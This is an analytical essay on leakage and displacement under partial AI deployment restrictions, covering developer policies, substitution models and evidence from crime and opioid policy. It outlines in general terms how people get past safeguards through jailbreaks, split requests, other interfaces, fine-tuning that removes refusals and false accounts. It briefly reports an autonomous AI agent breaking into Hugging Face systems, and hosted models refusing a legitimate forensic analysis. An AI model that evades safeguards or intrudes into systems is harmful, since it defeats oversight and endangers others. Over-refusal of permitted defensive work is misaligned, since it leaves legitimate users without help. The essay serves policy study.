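# Workarounds and user displacement under partial AI deployment restrictions

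## What a partial restriction is and how it can leak

A partial restriction is a limit that an AI developer puts on some features, users, regions or degrees of autonomy of a service while the rest of the service stays available. Developers use one when a released model turns out to be dangerous in some respect, or when they expect a model to be dangerous in some respect but want to release it anyway. Withdrawing the model entirely removes the danger, but also removes the model's benefits. The drawback of a partial restriction is leakage, which means that some of the restricted use continues, either through a gap in the restriction or on another developer's model.

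*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the limits a developer can place on a model into five groups. A developer can block or approve particular users, cap how often people call the model, limit its capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. All of these except shutdown are partial restrictions, and developers can combine them. For example, an outside auditor might still be allowed to retrain a model that everyone else can only query. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses the same list and adds that developers need thresholds for when to impose these limits, along with continuous logging and monitoring.

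Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides recent examples of three types of restriction. It disabled a feature when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It excludes a group by limiting Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners, as its *Covered Models* sets out. The nearest example of a blocked region, though not a clean one, is described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After a US export-control order aimed at foreign nationals, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. It then restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first, while partners abroad waited.

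The fourth type, a cap on autonomy, applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or running code with little supervision. Some developers make the user confirm an agent's plan before the agent acts on it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

### Misuse and misalignment

Developers restrict models to reduce two kinds of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a model to cause harm. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model itself pursues or does something its developer and users did not intend.

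Who works around a restriction, and why, depends on whether the developer is worried about misuse or misalignment. If the worry is misuse, the people the developer most wants to stop also have the most reason to look for another way in. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying that adversaries who could profit from a model like Mythos will be motivated to get around its safeguards. If the worry is misalignment, the typical user only wants to get work done, and may switch to another agent if the current one keeps stopping for approval. Whether that switch leads to harm depends on whether the new model has the same fault, whereas an attacker can take the same plan to any service.

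### Routes of leakage

The routes below are ordered by how far they take the user from the restricted product. Roughly, the further the user goes, the less the developer can see or stop.

The most direct workaround for a blocked user is to rephrase the request or split it into smaller steps that look innocent on their own. A way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak. The developer can counter jailbreaks with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they flag as dangerous. This workaround is as visible to the developer as any can be, because every prompt and answer passes through the developer's own service. The developer can block a request immediately, retrain the classifier and close the account.

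Misuse spread across many requests is harder to detect than misuse in a single request. A harmless-looking prompt may be one of hundreds of slight variants or part of an espionage campaign, and Anthropic's privacy documentation gives this as the reason for keeping prompts and outputs for a while. The company also sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. With this safety margin, a prompt that only just gets past the classifier should still be harmless. Anthropic therefore grades jailbreaks by how far they reach. Minor ones reach only into the margin and hardly count as leaks, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours, which more or less undoes the restriction.

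The next way around a restriction is through another interface of the same product. One model may be available through a website, a phone app, a coding tool and several cloud companies' platforms, so removing a button from the app does not restrict the others. The developer is responsible for closing this gap because it sets the terms on which each interface offers the model. It can do so by applying the limit to the model instead of the app. Anthropic does this for its most capable models, applying one set of policies in its own products and on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

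The API is the interface through which other software calls a model, and its limits often differ from those of the consumer app. A blocked user can write a program that calls the model directly, or use a product that another company has built on it. The second workaround is harder to block because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily but needs identity checks and data-sharing agreements to reach those customers' own users.

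Some business contracts limit monitoring further. Their "zero data retention" terms prevent Anthropic from storing the prompts and outputs it wants for spotting patterns. Anthropic at first refused these terms for its strongest models. It then allowed them for eligible customers while it builds a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's classifiers still check this traffic in real time, so the company can block a single bad request, but it has much less history to search for bad requests that looked harmless.

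Many developers also sell fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen data. Fine-tuning can change what the model refuses. As long as the developer hosts the fine-tuned model, the developer can withdraw it or end fine-tuning for everyone.

A user can also switch to an older or weaker model from the same developer. Sometimes the developer arranges this itself. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a risky request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as lacking the reasoning ability to complete such requests. Anthropic also limits biologists and chemists as a group to Opus-class models while it sets up a vetted programme for stronger ones, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. The developer still controls its old models and could withdraw them too, but it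 may monitor their use less closely. Anthropic's stricter retention rules, for example, cover only the models on its list, and eligible customers can still use earlier ones with zero data retention.

People whom the developer has excluded by age, location or lack of approval can still get access by giving false details, buying or borrowing somebody else's login, or breaking into one. The developer still sees all their traffic and can block any request, but the traffic appears under the wrong name. Blocking by internet address or demanding identity documents makes this harder. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a company considers keeping its model running only for vetted customers, then shuts it down completely because attackers could hijack the vetted accounts.

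Once a user leaves for a competitor, the first developer can no longer stop what that person does, and sees at most a drop in traffic. O'Brien and colleagues think a full shutdown is more likely to cause this than a targeted limit, since it can break the applications that customers have built. The competitor can still see and block the same person if it has its own safeguards and chooses to use them. That is one reason the framework asks developers to share information about threats.

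Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, or "weights", and no one can recall them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the following edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, note that hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't stop someone who already has a copy. Fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals, and no provider can withdraw the result. O'Brien and colleagues call their own toolkit "largely unenforceable" for such models. Malicious users may also be able to study an open-weight model in private to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, then return to the restricted product with a better prompt.

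### What becomes of a blocked use

A blocked use can only continue through a workaround, move to a substitute (displacement), or end. In a workaround, the person still reaches the restricted model or capability through another prompt, another interface, the API, fine-tuning or a false account. In displacement, the person switches to another model or tool that is good enough for the task, which could be one of the developer's older models, a competitor's model or an open-weight model.

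If a restriction applies to N uses, of which W continue by workaround and D move to a substitute, then

leakage = (W + D) / N.

Suppose a developer restricts 100 uses. Of these, 20 continue through workarounds, 50 move to a rival and 30 end. Leakage is 70%, but that combined figure doesn't show that the developer can still do something about the 20 workarounds.

Leakage also differs from harm, because a substitute may do the job badly. In that case, 70% leakage could go with a large fall in danger. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the substitute is just as good, the restricted model's marginal risk was small to begin with, and the restriction had little harm to prevent. Anthropic applies the same idea in its proposed severity score for jailbreaks, where a jailbreak scores low on capability gain if weaker, widely available models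 can reach the same result. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and still add up to a large one.

A restriction that makes someone give up has not always succeeded, because that person may have been a nurse with a question about a lab result rather than someone planning serious harm.

Developers usually have a count of blocked requests, which doesn't show what users did next. A thousand blocks in a week look the same in the log whether all the users gave up or all of them opened a rival's app five minutes later. One person trying variants of a request can produce a large part of the total. A successful workaround produces no block, so the count could fall as a jailbreak spreads among users, and a reader might mistake that for declining interest in misuse.

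The count also changes when the developer adjusts the classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5 to let through more benign questions, and found in testing that biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%, though nobody's intentions had changed. The launch figure that SecurityWeek reported, at least 95% of sessions with no fallback, is informative for a customer worried about interruptions. It is close to useless as a measure of misuse, because the 95% combines people who never asked for anything sensitive with anyone who asked and got through.

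Telling the outcomes apart requires following users after the block, across accounts and products and into rival services. A single developer can rarely do this, and nobody can when the model runs on a private computer.

### Where the evidence comes from

Leakage is very hard to measure directly, so the evidence on it comes from several kinds of work, each of which misses different things. Bengio and colleagues write that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

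Formal models start from assumptions about users, substitutes and costs, and derive the conditions under which a restriction lowers total harm. They show which quantities matter, but not how large those quantities are. Researchers on policing, medicines and blocked websites have long measured such quantities in their own fields by comparing behaviour before and after a restriction and counting what moved elsewhere. Their findings may not carry over to AI users, who may need only to open another tab to switch to another AI model.

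In the AI field's own safeguard tests, testers attack a restricted model and record how often they get through. A success proves that a workaround exists, but the tests don't measure how many people would use it. A professional tester may also be far more skilled and patient than the average user, or less so than a state-backed attacker.

Natural experiments are the best source on users' actual behaviour and come closest to measuring displacement. In these, a service disappears for reasons unrelated to its users' conduct, and researchers track where those users go. Unfortunately, sudden disappearances usually involve a whole service or model rather than one feature, and the people in the data are overwhelmingly ordinary customers.

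For partial restrictions, the evidence includes case reports from journalists, companies and regulators. These reports can show how and when a particular limit failed, but not how often limits fail. They also over-represent failures, because restrictions that work are less likely to be reported.

The last source is observations of malicious users, drawn from developers' threat reports and from forums where these users compare tools. They are the right population to study for misuse risk, and no other source covers them directly. But they try to hide, so the sample includes only those whom a developer caught or who talked where a researcher could read it.

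## Models of substitution and how company policies use them

Leakage counts uses, but a developer restricts a model to reduce harm, and the two can diverge a long way. Take 100 harmful uses of a model and set the average harm of each at one unit. After a restriction, s of these uses continue by workaround, d move to a substitute and the rest end. If h_w is the average harm of a use that continues by workaround, and h_d the average harm of one that moves, then

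harm avoided = 100 − s × h_w − d × h_d.

In an invented example, 100 uses each do one unit of harm before a restriction. Afterward, 20 continue by workaround at full harm (s = 20, h_w = 1) and 30 move to a substitute (d = 30), so leakage is 50%. If the substitute is half as harmful per use (h_d = 0.5), the restriction prevents 100 − 20 − 15 = 65 units of harm. If it is twice as harmful (h_d = 2), the restriction prevents 20. If h_d is above about 2.67, the restriction increases total harm, because the 30 displaced uses then do more harm than the 80 uses that left the restricted model did before.

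A displaced use can do more harm than the original if the substitute is more capable or if nobody monitors it. Still, 2.67 is a high threshold. If only 10 uses moved, h_d would have to exceed 8 before the restriction backfired. If 80 moved and none ended, anything above 1 would be enough. A restriction therefore backfires when nearly all uses move or when the substitute is far more dangerous.

Average leakage can also overstate a restriction's benefit if the most harmful users are the most likely to get around it. Suppose serious attackers make 20 of the 100 uses but do 60 of the 100 units of harm, and all 20 uses continue because the attackers have the patience to find workarounds. Then h_w is 3. The other 80 uses do half a unit each, and 30 of those move to an equally good substitute. The restriction avoids 100 − 60 − 15 = 25 units of harm. If every use had been equally harmful, the same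 leakage of 50 uses would have left 50 units avoided.

The formula leaves out the benefit that legitimate users lose when the restriction blocks them too. It also leaves out time, since a restriction that delays attackers for a year may be worth having even if all of them have an alternative by then.

### Marginal risk

If nobody could work around the restriction, it would prevent 100 − d × h_d units of harm, which is the marginal risk of the restricted capability. This risk can be zero no matter how dangerous the capability looks in a test.

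Kapoor and colleagues set out the framework in 2024, during the debate over open-weight models. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) summarises their argument that the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes, and that easy customisation and weak monitoring produce both the benefits and the harms of such models. Weak monitoring also raises h_d when a blocked user moves to an open-weight model.

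Any estimate of marginal risk depends on which "other tools" count. If a developer compares each new model with whatever is on the market that month, five releases in a row could each add 10% to the risk and look minor, while the total rises by 61%. Bengio and colleagues warned about this cumulative problem. Developers can avoid it by comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way without frontier AI, and it credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* as a partial source for its criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly suggests a comparison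 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 when considering whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts.

A fixed baseline date also has a drawback. A 2026 model could look very dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 yet add almost nothing to what an attacker can download for free. Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's analysis of the policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Reporting both at least lets readers see when the overall risk is large even though the marginal risk is small.

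### When attackers and defenders find substitutes at different speeds

Commey's model adds time as a factor and distinguishes between the groups of people a restriction affects. In it, a laboratory has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must choose a release policy. It can offer the model only through a service it controls, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with default safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Partial restrictions on a hosted model fall under the first option, controlled access.

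Three groups want the capability. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many with little money.

In Commey's model of controlled access, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so a group that has searched for six months without success is as likely to succeed in the next month as one that has just started. λ is the combined rate across all routes: developing a model independently, stealing one, training a copy on another model's outputs, buying access through an intermediary, or using a competitor's release. The average wait is 1/λ years, which is about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries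 and 1.43 years for defenders at Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

Proposition 1 is about how much access each group gets over time under restriction, with later access counting for less. Compared with the access it would have had from an immediate release, a group gets the share

λ / (λ + ρ),

where ρ is the yearly discount rate. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 73% and defenders 67%. Because the share rises with λ, restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster.

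Proposition 2 is about a particular date. By time t, a member of a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and release adds something only in the remaining cases. If q is how useful the model is to that group,

capability added by release = q × e^(−λt).

After one year, with q = 1 for both groups, a sophisticated adversary has a 61% chance of having obtained a substitute without the release, and a defender has a 50% chance. Release therefore adds e^(−0.95), or about 0.39 of the capability, for adversaries and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, for defenders. On these numbers, the restriction holds defenders back more than the adversaries it is meant for.

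The gap is small and easy to shrink or reverse. In the full set of baseline values, Commey makes the model slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), which brings the two figures to 0.43 and 0.47. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do (a rate of 1.5 against 0.2), and release adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more capability for adversaries because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

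Opportunistic attackers matter more to the policy choice than this comparison does. They rarely pursue substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them almost the full capability. If the model were equally useful to every group, and a unit of capability counted equally for everyone, release would add about 0.50 to defence and 1.39 to attack. Nobody knows whether a unit does count equally. One maintainer with a good model might fix a flaw that a thousand amateurs would otherwise have exploited, or the fix might go unused for months.

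Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better. Commey compares the four policies by scoring each on its benefits to users, the harm from both kinds of attacker, and a one-time penalty for releasing weights that can't be taken back. Higher scores are better. The last column of the table covers 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two rates.

| Policy | Score at baseline values | Share of combinations where it scores best |
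|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These percentages are shares of input combinations, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey allows for the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones. Within the middle set of ranges, its share falls from 25.3% in the quarter of combinations where adversaries substitute most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they substitute fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The number of amateurs a restriction would stop should probably matter more to a developer than whether a spy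 agency has another source.

Two of Commey's simplifications matter a lot for partial restrictions. Commey sets opportunistic misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level with minimally restricted weights, which in effect assumes that workarounds let little misuse through. Controlled access would score worse if jailbreaks and false accounts let through 30% instead. Commey also treats substitutes as either adequate or useless, but many real ones do part of the job, which is why the accounting formula needs h_d.

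The waiting times are also independent, so the model has no event that gives everyone a substitute at once. The release of a strong open-weight model comes close to being such an event. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Access is still somewhat unequal, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run the model, and a small hospital has nowhere near that many.

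#### Defenders who run into the restriction

Commey describes a July 2026 case in which a restriction hindered defenders. An autonomous AI agent had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but these refused requests containing real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion.

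In this case, refusals displaced a legitimate use, and the outcome was good because Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run its own model. The providers are unnamed, and there are no figures for how often such refusals happen or how long they delay a response. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own in reserve.

Developers can also try to favour defenders by letting them in first, which is roughly what Anthropic does when it limits Mythos 5 to approved partners. Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance that this creates a real head start. A defender has to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

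μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

with λ as the adversaries' rate. At the baseline, where μ is 2.5, a one-year window works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it works 11% of the time, and even an endless window would fail in eight cases out of nine. A developer that announces early access for defenders has told the public very little until the defenders report what they have fixed.

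### The argument that restriction displaces risk

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a broader case against restricting access. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that most countries can't train or host frontier models and depend on foreign cloud services or on open-weight models they can download and adapt. If somebody cuts off that access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects employees to turn to tools their employers haven't approved, countries to lean more heavily on foreign clouds, and users to go to providers outside Western regulation. Activity that someone could at least partly audit would then move to places where hardly anyone can audit it. In terms of the formula, Gomes expects d to be high and h_d to be above 1.

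Gomes supports the premise about dependence with good data. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer GPUs, the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15%.

The evidence that people evade restrictions is mostly about hardware. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But leakage is the share of blocked demand that gets through anyway, and Gomes has no figure for the purchases that the controls prevented, so $160 million could be most of the blocked demand or very little of it. It is also hard to infer from chip smuggling what ordinary users do when an app removes a feature. Switching models is far easier than smuggling a server, which suggests more displacement,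 but those users also have much less at stake.

A survey by the research firm Gartner measures AI use more directly. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders surveyed in spring 2025, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that the organisation had prohibited. This is leakage from an employer's ban, but one disobedient employee is enough to put an organisation in the 69%, and suspicion counts as much as proof. The survey figure also has no comparison with use before the ban, so it could result from a ban that cut use by nine-tenths or from one that everybody ignored.

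Gomes also cites the growing supply of open-weight models. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Substitutes are therefore plentiful, at least for easy tasks. Their availability doesn't show whether a restriction led anyone to use them, since people also download models to save money, to keep their data private or out of curiosity.

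Gomes has no direct data for the last premise, that the activity does more harm after it moves. The nearest support is an experiment in which researchers removed an open-weight model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. Gomes points out that they did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting open weights would not fix that weakness. This is a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, though their developers can at least shut off the fine-tuning.

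The argument is weaker against partial restrictions than against total ones because Gomes's prediction concerns restriction *without governed alternatives*. If people have a monitored cloud service and subsidised access, Gomes expects more of the activity to stay where someone can audit it, although people set on avoiding oversight would still leave. A partial restriction usually leaves such an alternative, because the rest of the service keeps running. If Fable 5 blocks a biologist's question, the biologist can still put it to an older Claude model that Anthropic also monitors. Someone in an excluded country may have nothing comparable, so Gomes's worry applies much more to regional blocks than to disabled features.

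Gomes prefers to distribute weights widely and build checks into the chips that run them, under an international institution loosely like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would require new hardware and a treaty-like agreement, so it can't help a developer who has to decide this week what to do about a dangerous feature.

### What company policies do about rivals

Developers have written the idea of substitution into their safety policies, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model at either level.

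However, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

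OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary deployment decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether safeguards are good enough, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models alongside the capability and safeguards of OpenAI's own. For this judgement, the framework does not require OpenAI to make the public acknowledgement or to stay ahead of the rival. A lenient reading of the baseline could therefore have some of the same effect as the clause without being made public.

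OpenAI plans to change the framework. In August 2026 it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current text, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite. Two weeks later OpenAI still used the framework to class its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law. That document has no clause on rivals, and in it OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The clause on rivals in the voluntary framework presumably can't release the company from those legal requirements.

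Under its previous policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which first took effect in February 2026, because the overall risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

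Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its plans and its recommendations differ little for models that could help someone with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers and vetted exemptions for trusted users, and expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously.

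The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it promises to do itself grows with model capability. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, it recommends that developers be able to withstand well-funded teams, including those that try to steal the weights. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as the existing ones, covering a wider set of uses, and policy proposals for detecting such threats early.

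Anthropic also has commitments that depend on competitors, but these would raise its safeguards. It aims to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. OpenAI starts from its full safeguards and may reduce them if a rival is careless. Both companies could end up with the same level of safeguards, but OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause that allows this reduction. Anthropic can stay at its own lower level without an announcement, although its Risk Reports have to explain why it thinks the risks are justified.

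#### Could every firm cite the others?

The same accounting supports such clauses. In the example with 20 workarounds and 30 displaced uses, the restriction avoids 50 units of harm if the substitute is as harmful per use as the original. If a rival then releases a comparable model without safeguards, and 70 uses move instead of 30, the restriction avoids only 10 units but still blocks just as many legitimate users. If the rival's model is even 15% more harmful per use because nobody monitors it, the restriction does net harm, and a developer that could never adjust its restrictions would have to keep it anyway.

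Such releases are also quite likely. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber capability will not stay within a few American laboratories for long, and the best open-weight models already trail closed ones by only months.

Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it, as Fortune (2025) reported. They worried that each firm could point to the others until all of them had weak safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival partly prevents this. If three firms' safeguards stop 95%, 90% and 60% of attacks, and all three have OpenAI's clause, the two stronger firms can cite the weakest and come down to just above 60%. The weakest firm can't cite either of them, so its level limits how far the others can fall. If that firm has published open weights with removable safeguards, the limit is close to zero.

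OpenAI's other main condition, that the change not meaningfully raise the overall risk, may not help much either. Once attackers can use the weakest firm's model, a second weakly protected model adds little risk, and the same reasoning applies to the next firm. After all three are down at 60%, the firm that was careless to begin with has no reason to improve, because the attackers it turned away could go to the other two. Every step passes a test of marginal risk, but together the steps lead to an outcome none of the firms would have chosen.

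The firms also have to agree on whose safeguards are weaker. If each rates its own at 90% and the other's at 60%, both are permitted to relax theirs. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. The clause doesn't require any outside body to agree. The company could also gain customers by loosening a restriction. Commey calls a laboratory's private ranking of release policies a poor proxy for what is best for society, and notes that the bias can also favor restriction, because controlled access protects subscription revenue.

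Firms sometimes restrain themselves without waiting for others. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tightened security. These measures followed an incident involving OpenAI's own models and limited training without causing any customer requests to be refused, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do if a safeguard were driving paying users to a competitor.

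A developer can test a rival's model to find out whether its safeguards are weak. The developer also needs to know how many of the people it blocks would switch to the rival's model, and which ones, to judge whether relaxing its own safeguards would raise the overall risk. It is unclear whether Commey's opportunistic attackers would switch. Some of them may never look for the rival's model, in which case the developer's safeguards would keep stopping them long after becoming useless against a spy agency.

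## Displacement measured in policing, medicines and blocked websites

Criminologists have long asked whether people who meet an obstacle give up or go elsewhere, and sceptics have argued that a burglar stopped at one house will try the next. Economists have since asked the same question about prescription drugs and, more recently, blocked websites.

### Crime prevention

Situational crime prevention, such as locking the alley behind a row of houses, makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. Like a partial restriction, it closes one opportunity and leaves the others around it open.

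Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 checks for side effects. About 26% of the checks found signs of displacement. Another 27% found signs of the opposite, a fall in crime at places or targets the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with enough data to measure the size of these effects, displacement offset only part of the gain when it occurred, and diffusion was slightly more common.

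The percentages are based on the number of checks, so they don't show how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, a note on the review's data, many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support a confident conclusion. Most could not compare how much crime was displaced with how much was prevented.

Displacement rates also differed by type. Evaluators mostly looked for crime moving to other places, usually nearby streets, and found it in 23% of those checks. They rarely checked whether offenders had switched to other targets or other times, but when they did, they found a switch of target in 33% of cases and a switch of time in 36%. A blocked AI user who opens a rival's model has not changed location, so the 23% figure is probably the wrong one to apply to AI restrictions.

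Rewording a prompt is closer to what criminologists call tactical displacement, which means committing the same crime by another method. The evaluations were generally too weak to measure its rate reliably. One exception is a 2004 study by Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield of a scheme that closed off the backs of houses to burglars. After a delay, burglars broke in more often from the front. Crime in the area still fell substantially, so a workaround can become more common while the total goes down.

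Later research on policing has produced similar findings. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) pooled 59 tests of police efforts against problems such as vandalism, public drinking and abandoned buildings. Crime fell overall, and the reductions spilled over into surrounding areas. The effect was strongest where police worked with residents to change conditions at crime hot spots, while aggressive campaigns of arrests and street stops produced no significant reduction. Guerette and Bowers had left out targeted police tactics, so this evidence is largely separate from theirs.

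### Why displacement is usually partial

An offender who loses one opportunity has to find another and judge its risks, and many don't bother. Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book and found that only 43% would look for an alternative after being stopped. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

Offenders also tend to know the area around their home, their workplace and the route between them, and targets elsewhere take more effort and carry more uncertainty. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told a researcher that they had stopped working because the next suitable area was too far away. Some places attract crime because of features that few other places share, so if police suppress crime there, offenders may find nothing similar nearby.

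Diffusion of benefits has two likely causes. Offenders often don't know where a measure ends, so they avoid more places than it covers. Others know the limits but find that the remaining targets offer too little reward for the effort.

Much of this friction disappears when users can open a rival AI model in another browser tab. The rival will usually handle the same kinds of request, whereas a neighbouring house may be harder to burgle. Criminologists also mostly checked the streets next to the protected area over short periods, so they could easily have missed offenders who went further away, as users in effect do when they switch to another AI company.

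The uncertainty may carry over better to AI restrictions, because users can't see exactly what a classifier will block. One blocked request might deter an opportunistic attacker from trying several related ones. It could equally deter a nurse from asking about a drug dose, so diffusion from an AI restriction would bring harms as well as benefits.

The criminology has an advantage over most data on AI users in that its subjects are offenders and the outcome it measures is crime. Barr and Pease (1990) called displacement benign if, for example, burglars turn to shoplifting, and malign if the new pattern of crime is worse than the old one. A restriction on a painkiller seems to have caused malign displacement.

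### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Crushing the original pill released the whole dose at once, and people who misused it often snorted or injected the powder. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping that pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The change in effect disabled one feature of the product, while patients who swallowed the pill as prescribed got the same relief at the same price.

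Misuse of OxyContin then fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). Some people kept misusing it through workarounds, either by taking too many pills or by defeating the new formula. Others moved to heroin, which has similar effects and is often cheaper. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes, Cicero and Ellis found that 33% had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped using drugs altogether.

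US heroin deaths roughly tripled between 2010 and 2013. The new OxyContin pill replaced the old one nationwide at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from other changes around 2010. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill caused the rise, heroin deaths should have grown most where OxyContin misuse had been most common, and they did. Before 2010, the level and trend of heroin deaths had been nearly identical in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards, each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolating to the whole country, Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths through 2013 to the new pill.

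Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also used timing. They ran a statistical test to find the month in which the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed. The result was September 2010, the month after the switch to reformulated OxyContin. None of the seven other opioids that US drug authorities track showed a downturn that quarter, so a general fall in opioid use is an unlikely explanation.

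Evans and colleagues found no overall reduction in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, with roughly one additional heroin death for each opioid death prevented. Combined deaths fell relative to their earlier trend in states with high oxycodone use but little heroin, but not in states where both were common.

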